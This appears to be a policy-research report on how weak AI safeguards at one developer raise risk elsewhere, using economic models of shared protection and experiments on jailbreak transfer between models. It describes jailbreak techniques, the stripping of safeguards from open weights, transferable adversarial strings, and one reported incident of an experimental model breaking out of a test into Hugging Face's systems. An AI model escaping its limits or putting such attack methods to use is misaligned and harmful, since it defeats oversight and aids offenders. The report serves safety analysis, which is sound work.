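# Safety spillovers from one AI developer's weak safeguards

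## What safeguards do, and how one developer's can affect another's

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, add safeguards to keep people from using them for serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of practice in the European Union, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and international forums, found large differences between developers and no commonly adopted standards. Someone who can't get harmful help from one model can try another. What one company's safeguards achieve therefore depends partly on its competitors, and releasing a capable model with weak safeguards can raise the risk to people who never use it. These effects are called spillovers, and measuring them requires first establishing what safeguards do and what counts as one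 developer's weakness affecting another.

### The main kinds of safeguard

Refusal training happens before release. Developers show a model examples of good answers, have people rate its own answers, and adjust it towards the ones that rate well, until it declines requests for dangerous help. They then look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should have refused, and train the model to resist the ones they find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with over 100 expert contributors, lists some jailbreaking methods: writing the request in Morse code, writing it in a language that is rare in the training data, or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. For example, a would-be car thief can ask in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch and in another which wires have to touch.

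Filters are programs separate from the model. An input filter checks what the user sends, an output filter checks what the model is about to send back, and either can block the exchange. Filters can catch requests that get past the model's refusal training, but they use extra computing power and some attacks get past them too.

Monitoring covers a user's activity over time. A monitor that reads both of the car thief's conversations is more likely to detect the theft than a filter that checks one message. When monitoring identifies an offender, the developer can ban the account, but the ban is only about as effective as the developer's ability to recognise the same person if they return. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that such enforcement can also shut out people doing legitimate safety research.

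Some developers also remove hazardous material, such as virology papers, from the training data so that the model never learns it.

### Closed and open-weight models

Most of these measures depend on where the model runs. Users can reach a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, the trained numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can then download, run and modify them. People often call such models "open source", though most developers don't release the training data and code.

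Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot enforce filters, monitoring or bans on people who run the model on their own machines. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that these measures require control over access to the model, which the developer loses when someone runs a private copy. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, as the makers of the Qwen models did, but users can leave it out. Companies that host open-weight models for others can still monitor what their customers do, but not what people do with private copies.

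When a developer releases a model's weights, the refusal training comes with them, but fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can undo it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, therefore puts more emphasis on filtering the training data, since no user can reactivate an ability that the model never learned. Filtering still leaves a gap, because a user can give the model the missing documents along with the question.

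A developer cannot take back a model after releasing its files for download. Hosting sites can delete the files, which stops casual users, but copies remain. If the developer publishes a corrected version, nobody has to install it.

Whether an open-weight model's safeguards are weak depends on how strong they are after somebody has tried to remove them, since offenders will use that version of the model. Offenders don't need the skill to remove the safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues describe a chain in which a professional team removes a model's safeguards and republishes the model, and ordinary users then download it.

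### Externalities, and three effects of weak safeguards

An externality is a harm or benefit that a decision brings to people who had no part in it. Suppose a tenant in a block of flats props the street door open so he doesn't have to look for his keys. He gets all of the convenience, but the risk of burglary rises for every flat in the building, including those with good locks. Because his neighbours bear most of that risk, he props the door open more often than the residents together would choose.

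The *International AI Safety Report* notes that AI developers bear only some of the harm their models could cause. A company that skips a safeguard saves time and money and spares its customers some annoying refusals, but most victims of any resulting crime will have no connection to the company.

This cost can reach the strangers in three ways, which are worth keeping apart because they call for different remedies.

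People who would otherwise have done no harm can do harm with the developer's own model. This harm can be accidental as well as criminal. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that harms such as bad medical advice grow with the number of people exposed to the model, whatever other companies do.

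A weakly guarded model can also undo the protection that other developers' safeguards provide. If a careful company refuses to help a fraudster and he gets the same help from a weakly guarded model, the careful company has spent money on a safeguard that did not stop him.

A release with weak safeguards can also put pressure on other developers to weaken theirs. Safeguards cost money and slow down releases, so a company has a reason to cut its own when a competitor does without them.

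The first two effects overlap in the fraudster's case because he commits his fraud with the weak model. A workable rule is to count the harm as lost protection if, without the weak model, he would have tried a guarded one and failed, and as direct harm if he only ever used the weak model.

### Measuring a spillover against what would have happened

The three effects together make up the spillover, which can be written as a difference:

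spillover = expected harm with weak safeguards − expected harm if the developer had released the same model with strong safeguards

"Expected" means that each possible harm is weighted by its probability, so a small rise in the chance of a mass-casualty attack can outweigh thousands of petty scams. The sum excludes the developer's own losses, such as lawsuits or departing customers. If the sum is negative, weak safeguards did more good than harm.

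Suppose 100 people want an AI model's help with a certain fraud, and each one who gets it does one unit of harm. The only capable model on the market has strong safeguards, and 10 people get past them. A second company then finishes an equally capable model.

| What the second company does | People who get help | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Releases nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Releases the model with strong safeguards | 15 | 15 |
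| Releases the model with weak safeguards | 50 | 50 |

In the middle row, five people who failed with the first model find a gap in the second model's safeguards. In the last row, half of the 100 still get nothing, because they never hear of the weak model or cannot get it to run. The release adds 40 units of harm, which is the difference between the last row and the first. Of these, 35 are spillover from weak safeguards, the difference between the last row (50) and the middle row (15). The other five come from the existence of a second capable model, and bringing its refusal training up to the usual standard would not have prevented them.

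High capability and weak safeguards are easy to confuse because weak safeguards do little damage unless the model is also capable. If the new model had not been capable enough to help with the fraud, its safeguards would have made no difference and there would have been no spillover. A very capable model with excellent safeguards may still add some risk, but that risk is not a spillover in this sense.

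Developers choose separately whether to publish a model's weights and how much protection to build in, but in much public discussion "open" and "unsafe" are close to synonyms. The title of CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the danger to openness itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) records that several developers of open-weight models have added safeguards or published companion filters, while a closed model may have poor filters and nobody reading the logs. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, warn against assuming that closed release is safe in itself, and note that customers who are allowed to fine-tune a closed model can weaken its safeguards too.

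The definition compares models released in the same form. An open-weight model with only refusal training is compared with an equally capable open-weight model whose developer filtered the training data and made the safeguards hard to remove. Comparing an open-weight model with the same model kept closed would instead measure the effect of publishing the weights.

The distinction affects what advice is worth giving developers. If no known safeguard could survive a determined attempt to remove it, the first difference would be close to zero and the second would contain nearly all the harm. Telling developers of open-weight models to add better safeguards would then be useless, and their only real choice would be whether to publish, when, and to whom first. There are options between full publication and none. Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's model GLM-5.3, which the company gave to vetted security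 partners first, then offered more widely through an interface, and published in full only after finishing its safety evaluations.

### Five routes

A weak release can lead to harm beyond its own users by five routes.

- Switching: an offender whom a guarded model refuses goes to the weak one instead.
- Transfer: an offender prepares a jailbreak on the weak model, where nobody is watching and attempts are cheap, and then uses it on a guarded one.
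- Use of outputs: an offender collects harmless-looking answers from a guarded model and gives them to the weak one, either as pieces of a larger task or as training examples (training one model on another's outputs is called distillation).
- Altered weights: somebody removes the safeguards from a published model, or trains it for a harmful purpose, and passes the altered copy on.
- Competitors' response: other developers relax their own safeguards because the weak model has made them costlier to keep or seemingly less useful.

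Altering weights requires an open-weight model. The other four can also start from a closed model, though its developer has some chance of noticing and stepping in.

How much harm goes through a route depends on the offenders as much as on the models. For switching, Williams and colleagues ask whether bad actors know that the model with weak safeguards exists, whether they can move to it easily, and whether using two models together helps them more than using either alone. The answer to each question may be yes or no. A criminal may stay with a famous chatbot because he has never heard of one that would suit him better, and having to install and run a model instead of using a website is a real obstacle for many people.

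### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The debate over open-weight models has a related concept, marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds compared with a stated baseline. Kapoor and colleagues made it central to their method for assessing misuse. For example, a language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but a web search can find the same information. They also ask analysts to count existing defences, such as the spam filter that a phishing email has to get through whether a person or a model wrote it.

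The result then depends on the choice of baseline. Kapoor and colleagues mention existing technology, closed models, and a hypothetical version of the same model under more restricted release. Williams and colleagues add human performance, the state of the world in some earlier year, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of its open-weight gpt-oss release, used as its baseline the open and closed models already available, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than it had in earlier releases because it could do so little once the weights were out.

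The spillover defined above is a marginal risk measured against the same model with strong safeguards. Comparing a model with whatever is already available answers a different question, and can make a series of releases look harmless. In the invented fraud example, one weak model raised the number of successes to 50. If a third company releases another weak model of the same ability and the number rises to 52, the new model has added only two successes measured against the existing market. But removing the earlier weak model would now also make little difference, because most of its users would move to the new one. Each company can correctly say that it makes almost no difference, even though the two together account for nearly all of the harm above the original level. The *International AI Safety Report* raises a milder version of this concern, that small increases in risk with each release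 can add up to a large one. This matters in practice because several companies' safety policies now let them consider a competitor's weaker safeguards when setting their own.

The size of a spillover depends on which other models are available, so anyone estimating it should state which ones they assume. The spillover will usually be largest for the first capable model with weak safeguards and smaller for later ones. It also fades with time if guarded models would have lost their lead anyway, because releasing a model with weak safeguards then only brings the harm forward by some months.

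### Benefits that spill over

Open-weight models also produce several positive externalities. A hospital or a bank can run one on its own machines without sending confidential data to an outside company. Users can adapt one to a language that the large developers neglect, and no provider can alter or withdraw it once they depend on it. Researchers who study how models work inside often need the weights, and AISI says it needs them for some of its own safety work. Defenders can use the models as well.

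A case from the summer of 2026 shows how closely these benefits can be tied to safeguards. Hall recounts in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the main hosting site for open-weight models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with leading commercial models. According to the company's account, quoted by The Stack, this meant submitting large volumes of real attack commands, which the providers' guardrails blocked. The models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker," Hugging Face said, as reported by Fortune (2026). The team instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on the company's own infrastructure, which also kept the attacker's data in-house.

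This story involves two separate benefits. Keeping the data at home was a benefit of open weights, and a GLM 5.2 with stricter refusals would have provided it equally well. Getting an answer at all was a benefit of looser safeguards, so it should be subtracted from the spillover's harm. How much to subtract depends on what strong safeguards would have looked like. Hall's article quotes Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, who says that some providers give special access to researchers working on defence, while academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. If guarded models reliably give vetted defenders access, much of the benefit would remain under strong safeguards; otherwise, a defender in the middle of an attack is better off with the less guarded model.

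## Economic models of shared protection

Well before AI developers existed, economists studied protection that depends on several parties' precautions, using sea walls, airline baggage and fires in blocks of flats as examples. They asked how much each party will do when its precautions also protect others. The answer depends on how the separate efforts combine.

### Sum, minimum and maximum

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an imaginary low-lying island, Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast (retold in Brooks, *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*). The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everyone, so an islander who builds a two-metre dyke wastes half his work if his neighbour's is only one metre high. Economists call this kind of protection a weakest-link good, a shared benefit whose level depends on the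 party that contributes least.

*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by Varian, applies Hirshleifer's three rules for how efforts combine to computer systems, and illustrates them with a city under attack. If the strength of the city's wall depends on the builders' total work, their efforts add up. If the enemy can climb over the wall at its lowest point, the smallest effort determines the protection. If the city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters, which is the "best-shot" case.

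In Varian's model each party chooses an effort x, pays c for each unit of it, and gains v if the system works. The chance P that it works rises with combined effort F, though each extra unit helps less than the one before. The first party's expected payoff is

P(F)·v₁ − c₁·x₁

where F is x₁ + x₂, the smaller of the two, or the larger of the two. Each party keeps adding effort until the next unit costs it more than the improvement is worth to it.

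An invented example illustrates the differences. Two firms depend on the same system. A working system is worth 16 to firm A and 9 to firm B, and each unit of effort costs either firm 1. The chance that the system works is F/(F + 1), so it is a half with one unit, two thirds with two, three quarters with three and four fifths with four. On its own, A would stop at three units, because a fourth raises the chance by only a twentieth, which is worth 0.8 to A. B would stop at two.

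| How efforts combine | What the firms do separately | Chance it works | Best for both together | Chance it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A does 3, B does nothing | 75% | 4 units in total | 80% |
| Minimum | Both do 2, or less | 67% at most | Both do 3 | 75% |
| Maximum | A does 3 and B nothing, or B does 2 and A nothing | 75% or 67% | One firm does 4 | 80% |

In the sum case B free-rides, since A has already done more than B would have done alone. Varian proves that in his model the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost always does all the work in this case. A still does too little, because it ignores the 9 that B stands to lose. A may also end up doing the work when B could do it at lower cost, if B cares less about the result.

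A firm cannot gain by free-riding in the minimum case, where protection depends on the lowest effort, because cutting its own effort also lowers its own protection. The firm willing to do more only matches the other's effort. Any equal level of effort from zero to two is stable, since neither firm gains by changing its effort alone. Varian expects the firms to settle on the highest of these levels, which both prefer, and he shows that they will do so if one firm chooses first and the other can see its choice.

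Varian says that in the maximum case the party that has the most at stake does everything, as in the sum case. But a party with less at stake can also end up doing everything. If B has already done its two units, A can't add to them. A would have to do three units of its own to raise the chance from 67% to 75%, a gain worth only 1.33 units to A, so it does nothing and free-rides on B's smaller effort.

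The weakest-link case produces the least free-riding in these models, although it sounds the most alarming. Identical parties have no shortfall, provided they settle on the highest stable level of effort. Everyone has to match each extra unit, so each party contributes its share of the improvement and receives its share of the benefit. In the sum case, the total effort of identical parties stays the same however many there are, while the ideal total grows with each party that benefits. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed the models' ranking in laboratory experiments, with the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot.

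That reassuring result depends on the parties being alike. When their costs differ, the party with the highest costs sets the level of protection for all. Varian points out that each additional party then makes a weakest-link system less reliable on average, since a larger group is more likely to include one with very high costs. Under the sum rule, more parties make the system more reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include one with very low costs. AI resembles the weakest-link case if offenders can always find the laxest developer. Thirty developers would then be riskier than three, even if the average developer were equally careful in both cases.

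Brooks objects that the island doesn't support the theory built on it. A nervous islander can build a wall around his own land, including the side that faces his neighbour. On a square island with two owners, he must wall three sides instead of two, but his neighbour's negligence no longer floods him. Together, the owners may build five sides of wall when four would protect the whole island, so acting separately wastes money but doesn't leave everyone exposed to the lowest dyke.

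An AI developer can't wall off part of the public from a competitor's model, but potential victims can sometimes protect themselves. A hospital that keeps its software patched depends less on whether the least careful developer's model will help an attacker break in. Each hospital pays extra for this protection, as Brooks's islander does.

### The interdependent security game

In the models above, all parties have the same level of protection. But in many real cases, each party faces its own risk and also some risk from the others. In 1988, for example, terrorists in Malta checked in a bag containing a bomb on an airline with minimal security. The bag changed planes in Frankfurt and again at Heathrow, where nobody inspected it, and the bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) modeled this problem as a game in *Interdependent Security*.

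Two identical airlines each decide whether to screen the bags that passengers check in with them. Screening costs c per trip. Without it, an airline has a probability p of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane, and a probability q of loading one that is transferred to the other airline and explodes there. An airline whose plane explodes loses L. Screening removes both risks from the bags checked in with that airline, but it doesn't cover bags transferred from the other airline, because there is no time to check them.

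With p = 0.2, q = 0.3, L = 100 and c = 17, an airline's expected cost is as follows.

| | The other airline screens | The other airline doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | c = 17 | c + qL = 47 |
| This airline doesn't | pL = 20 | pL + (1 − p)qL = 44 |

The last cell includes the factor (1 − p) because a bomb from the other airline does extra damage only if the airline's own negligence hasn't already destroyed the plane.

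If the other airline screens, screening is worthwhile whenever c is below pL, which is 20. If the other airline doesn't, screening is worthwhile when c + qL is less than pL + (1 − p)qL, which simplifies to c being below p(1 − q)L, or 14. The threshold is lower because an airline that pays for screening may still lose the plane to a bag from the other airline.

A cost of 17 lies between the two thresholds, so the game has two equilibria, outcomes in which neither airline gains by changing its choice alone. Either both airlines screen, at a cost of 17 each, or neither does, at a cost of 44 each. If neither is screening, an airline that starts alone raises its cost from 44 to 47. Both would much prefer that both screen, but each needs to believe that the other will.

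When screening costs less than 14, both airlines screen without any prompting. Between 20 and 44, both would still gain if both screened, but each does better by not screening, even when the other screens. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. At a cost of 17, a promise is enough, because an airline that trusts the other's promise wants to keep its own. At 25, each would break its promise as soon as it believed the other's, so an agreement needs a penalty.

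The incentive to invest in protection can weaken much further when more parties are involved. On a computer network, an intruder who breaks into one machine can often reach the rest, so each unprotected neighbour adds another way in. Kunreuther and Heal's condition for investing is then c < p(1 − q)ᵐL, where m is the number of unprotected neighbours. If p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and L = 100, the threshold is 18 with one such neighbour, about 7 with ten and 0.1 with fifty. Suitcase bombs don't have this effect because each can destroy only one plane, whereas a virus can infect every machine it reaches. An altered copy of an open-weight model is more like the virus, because one offender's use of it doesn't prevent another's.

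### Tipping

When a game has two equilibria, changing one party's behaviour may be enough to change everybody's, which is called tipping. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) illustrates this with three airlines. Airlines 1 and 2 can screen bags for 85 per trip, while Airline 3 would have to pay 200. Airline 3's unscreened bags are three times as dangerous to the other two airlines as theirs are to each other.

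When no airline screens, screening is worthwhile for airlines 1 and 2 only if it costs them less than 63 each. If a regulator or a trade association makes airline 3 screen, that threshold rises to 90. Their actual cost is 85, so they choose to screen too. Expected costs fall from 433 to 85 for each of them and from 352 to 200 for airline 3, even though airline 3's new equipment costs more than twice as much as theirs. Airlines 1 and 2 could even have paid airline 3 to screen and still saved money.

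In a larger group the change can spread step by step, with the first convert persuading a second and the two of them persuading a third. Heal and Kunreuther find that, under their assumptions, the smallest group that can tip the rest into changing consists of those who pass on the most risk, and it is also the cheapest group to pay. For AI, this suggests beginning with the developer whose model does the most to undo other companies' safeguards. Further improvements by an already careful developer would do little to persuade others to change.

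Tipping requires that losses not simply add up, which limits how far the analogy goes. If two bombs did twice the damage of one, an airline with a careless partner would face a cost of c + qL with screening and pL + qL without it. The qL cancels, so the threshold is pL whatever the partner does, and no airline's decision affects another's. Losses from AI-assisted fraud do add up in this way. The condition fits better for a disaster so large that a second one would hardly matter to the company, such as an incident that leads a government to shut down the whole industry.

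Tipping also does not occur when a party can protect itself completely, as with a fully effective vaccine. Each person who gets vaccinated then reduces everyone else's reason to do so. Tipping does not occur with research whose results others can use, either. Work on better safeguards is at least partly like this, because a developer that expects a competitor to publish a good filter has less reason to build its own.

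Displacement, an offender's move from a well-protected target to a less protected one, might seem to make tipping easier. In Kunreuther and Heal's example, a burglar chooses at random among n houses. When one owner puts up an alarm sign, the risk to each of the other houses rises from 1/n to 1/(n − 1), which gives their owners more reason to buy alarms. Heal and Kunreuther likewise argue that as more airlines tighten security, the remaining ones become more attractive targets for terrorists.

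A burglar deterred from one house may rob another, which gives the next owner a reason to add protection. But an offender who moves to a less guarded AI model takes nothing from its developer and may well pay for a subscription. The developer has more reason to tighten its safeguards only if it is held responsible for the harm the offender does to other people.

Kunreuther and Heal contrast house alarm signs with LoJack, a hidden tracking device for stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have LoJack, so it discourages the theft of any car, and its buyers receive less than a tenth of the total benefit. An AI model's refusal works more like an alarm sign, since the offender learns at once to try somewhere else. Monitoring that he doesn't notice could work more like LoJack if it leads to his arrest, but if it leads only to a ban, he can still go to another model.

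### Three developers and one offender

Some AI models are much more capable than others, and none of these games includes this important difference. In a hypothetical example that does, three developers, A, B and C, each offer one model. An offender multiplies each model's capability, on a scale up to 100, by the chance of getting past its safeguards, and chooses the model with the highest result.

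| Developer | Capability | Chance of getting past the safeguards | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.02 | 2 |
| B | 95 | 0.05 | 4.75 |
| C | 70 | 0.95 | 66.5 |

The offender picks C by a wide margin. If A then halves its failure rate to 0.01, its product falls from 2 to 1, but the offender still picks C. A might spend a year of engineering on this improvement without preventing any harm.

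If C cuts its rate from 0.95 to 0.10, C's product drops to 7. The offender still picks C but gets about a tenth of what he got before, even though C's safeguards are still twice as leaky as B's. Once C's rate falls below about 0.07, the offender switches to B, and further improvements by C don't help because the limit stays at 4.75 until B improves as well.

For tasks that need a capability of at least 90, C's safeguards are irrelevant because its model can't do the job even when it complies. The offender goes to B, which refuses him 95% of the time. B's safeguards are therefore the ones that matter for these tasks, though he would turn to A if they improved enough.

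| Change | Best result for ordinary tasks | Best result for tasks needing 90 or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 (C) | 4.75 (B) |
| A's rate falls to 0.01 | 66.5 (C) | 4.75 (B) |
| C's rate falls to 0.10 | 7 (C) | 4.75 (B) |
| C's capability rises to 90, safeguards unchanged | 85.5 (C) | 85.5 (C) |

In the last row, C catches up, and the offender's chance of getting help with a demanding task jumps from 5% to 95%, although A and B haven't changed anything. Their safeguards protected the public from the most dangerous uses only while C was behind. The value of a careful developer's safeguards therefore depends on its lead time, the months between when a capability first appears in a guarded closed model and when it appears in a model whose safeguards users can remove.

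The product is a rough measure, since a model with 70% of the capability needed to finish a task may be useless to the offender. The rule can be written without it. Among the models that can do a given task, the offender's chance of success is the chance of getting past the weakest safeguards. This applies the minimum rule separately to each level of difficulty.

It also assumes that he tries only one model. If he tries both A and B on a demanding task, and the two outcomes are independent, his chance of success is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%. A's safeguards then matter, because making them perfect would lower that chance to 5%. On an ordinary task, C already gives him a 95% chance, so trying the others as well adds very little.

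### Which harms fit which model

Deliberate misuse by people who try several AI models comes closest to this capability-limited weakest link, especially when they are determined and have time and skill. If an offender knows of only one chatbot, that chatbot's safeguards matter even if a model with weaker safeguards exists. If 40 of 100 offenders know only developer A's model, halving A's failure rate from 0.02 to 0.01 prevents 0.4 successes on average. This effect is small, but a pure weakest-link model predicts no effect at all. Misuse by many casual offenders is therefore partly additive, while a mass-casualty attack, for which a few serious people would search carefully, fits the weakest-link rule better.

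Accidents such as bad medical advice add up across developers, because users don't seek out the model most likely to cause one. Suppose one developer has 500 million users and harms one in a million of them, while a second has 5 million users and harms ten in a million. The first causes 500 cases and the second causes 50. Halving the first developer's rate would prevent 250 cases, five times as many as shutting down the second would, assuming none of its users switched to another model. For deliberate misuse, the second developer could easily be the higher priority.

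Varian's sum case only partly applies to accidents. In his model, one party's effort makes another's less necessary, so everyone but the most motivated party stops making an effort. But when one company improves its medical answers, another company's customers don't benefit, so the other company can't free-ride on the improvement. Developers may still do too little about accidents, but only because they don't bear all of the harm.

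Finding defences is closer to a best-shot problem. If one company's AI model discovers a flaw in widely used software and the company reports it, the software's maintainers can fix it for everybody, and a second discovery of the same flaw adds nothing. The best-shot model predicts that most developers will leave such work to whichever has the most to gain from it, and that this developer will stop too early. But each organisation has to install the fix itself, and on a connected network one that doesn't may expose the others.

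How a single company matters therefore depends on the harm. C is the problem for ordinary misuse but is irrelevant to the hardest tasks for now. If A has the most users, its accidents probably make up most of the total, and it may also be the developer best placed to find defences.

### Where the models fit badly

Varian describes a party's precautions with one number, its effort. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) does the same for AI, representing all of safety as a single quantity that companies can raise by investing. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but a developer's safeguards can be strong against questions about pathogens and weak against requests for malicious code, or strong in English and weak in a language with little training data. The weakest developer may therefore differ depending on the purpose.

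Measuring even one of these strengths is difficult. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) notes that the field has had no systematic way to turn tests of safeguards into estimates of risk, and offers an example argument for doing so. A developer could not simply read the 0.02 and 0.95 in the example above off a test report, because the chance of getting past the safeguards depends on who is trying and for how long.

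Offenders respond to safeguards, unlike the sea around Anarchia, which doesn't respond to the height of the dykes. Varian briefly models a defender and an attacker who each choose an effort, with only the difference between the two counting. If the defender's cost of effort, relative to what it has at stake, is lower than the attacker's, the defender does just enough to make the attacker give up. If it is higher, the defender has to do everything it can, and the attacker keeps pushing. When an offender can switch between AI models, the relevant cost is that of attacking the easiest capable one, and a careful developer doesn't control that cost.

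Varian's model and the airline game fit AI worst in assuming that the parties who decide on precautions are also the ones who suffer when those precautions fail. Most victims of AI misuse are outsiders. Kunreuther and Heal briefly mention harm to outsiders, giving the example of a collapsing building that harms others besides its owners, and treat it as a reason for building codes.

The results change a lot when outsiders also depend on the firms' protection. In the first example, two firms with 25 at stake between them each put in two units of effort under the weakest-link rule, when three would have been best. If outsiders have another 225 at stake, the firms still put in two units each because their own incentives haven't changed, but the best level for everyone rises to ten. The finding that identical parties protect a weakest-link good well enough therefore holds only if nobody else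 depends on it.

Competition can weaken the private incentive further. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory test scenarios for AI models, includes one in which the safety leads of two fictional companies, OrionAI and NovaMind, are negotiating a joint standard. If one company enforces strict safeguards while the other quietly loosens its own, the high-paying borderline and malicious users move to the laxer company. Each company does best by being lax alone and worst by being strict alone, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are stipulated, so the scenario is not evidence of how real companies behave, but it does show that losing these users to a laxer competitor can be enough to turn a problem that trust could solve into one that needs enforcement.

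Even without any such revenue, the airline game changes when most of the loss falls on outsiders. Suppose each developer bears a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and a worse reputation, so that its own L is 10 instead of 100. The thresholds fall from 20 to 2 and from 14 to 1.4. At a cost of 17, neither developer invests in protection, and the equilibrium in which both do disappears. It returns only if each developer bears at least 85% of the loss. Below that share, persuading one developer to improve its safeguards does not change the other's decision.

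## Experiments on whether attacks carry over between models

In the example of the three developers, C's weakly guarded model was not useful for the most demanding tasks. It could still help an offender with them if the jailbreaks he prepares on it also work on A's or B's model. How much this adds to the spillover depends on how often jailbreaks carry over and on whether he could prepare them without C's weak safeguards.

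### The 2023 attack and attempts to repeat it

In 2023 Zou and colleagues published an automatic method for finding jailbreaks. It used a model's weights to search for a string of text, usually meaningless to people, that made the model more likely to comply with a harmful request. They ran the search on two open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried the strings on closed models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strings worked more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1. If that held generally, anyone with a small open-weight model could prepare attacks on most commercial chatbots.

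Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated Zou and colleagues' experiment with 13 open models and found that transfer was erratic. The strings did not increase harmful answers on three models with more thorough safety training, which were versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling. Strings prepared on the smaller Llama 2 model failed on the larger one, and vice versa. The researchers reproduced the success against GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They also used a stricter test of success, with a classifier judging whether each answer was harmful, whereas Zou and colleagues had looked for particular phrases.

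The 2023 method hardly works against newer closed models. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the method's attacks, prepared on a small Qwen model, had success rates of 2.0% on OpenAI's o4-mini and 2.7% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the strongest newer method in the same comparison reached 64% and 71%, so attacks can still transfer between models.

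### Predicting which attacks carry over

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a rule that would explain these erratic results. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters, on 313 harmful requests, each disguised in 33 known ways. Each model answered each of the resulting 10,329 adversarial inputs ten times, for a total of about two million answers. Another model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

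The researchers calculated two quantities from the ten scores. An attack's strength on the source model is its average score there. The attack succeeds on the target model if its highest score there is at least 0.5, because an offender can ask repeatedly and needs only one good answer.

They also measured how alike two models are inside. A model converts each input into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and inputs that it treats as similar end up close together. For 10,000 harmless instructions, the researchers found each one's 100 nearest neighbours in both models and calculated

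similarity = neighbour links present in both models ÷ neighbour links present in either

If two models agreed on 50 of the 100 neighbours every time, their similarity would be 50/150, or 0.33. Because the instructions are harmless, the measure doesn't depend on what the models refuse.

Twenty models form 380 ordered pairs of source and target. For each pair, the researchers tested how well an attack's strength on the source predicted its success on the target, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen attack that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen attack that failed. A value of 0.5 means that strength predicts success no better than chance, and 1 means that every successful attack was stronger on the source than every failed one.

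The AUROC, averaged over the two directions, rose with similarity. Some dissimilar pairs also had a high AUROC, but no very similar pair had a low one. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives just 15 pairs, and three of the six are versions of the same Llama model.

The AUROC can be high even when few attacks carry over. If a target complied with only ten of the 10,329 inputs, and those ten were the strongest on the source, the AUROC would be 1 but the success rate would be 0.1%. A high AUROC is useful to an attacker because he can start with the attacks that were strongest on the source.

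Angell and colleagues then tried to make models more similar. In three pairings, they trained a model from one family to imitate the harmless answers of a model from another, while preserving the imitator's own refusals of plainly harmful requests. Similarity rose in all three, with the largest increase from 0.28 to 0.42. Attacks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the model it imitated, both for the fixed set of known jailbreaks and for new ones prepared on the imitator. The imitated model never had to answer a harmful request during the training, so a developer watching for such requests would have found none.

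This is better evidence of a cause than the correlation across 380 pairs, because the researchers changed something and saw transfer rise. It is less clear that greater similarity caused the rise. Similarity jumped early in the training and then levelled off, and the gains in transfer didn't follow the same curve. The researchers suggest that their measure, taken at one layer of the model, misses part of the change. All the targets were open-weight models, tested without the separate filters that a closed service can add.

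### Why some kinds of attack fail to carry over

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representation. Suppose a network's output is

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is its representation of input x and w converts that representation into an output. A second network can calculate exactly the same function with a different representation, Q⁻¹φ(x), and a matching conversion, Qᵀw, because the Q's cancel. Any change to x then affects both networks equally. But adding a disturbance δ to the representation changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ, and these are equal only if the two representations happen to line up. If Q is a random rotation and the representation has 4,096 numbers, their formula implies that the second network feels on average about 1% of the force, and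 as often as not in the wrong direction.

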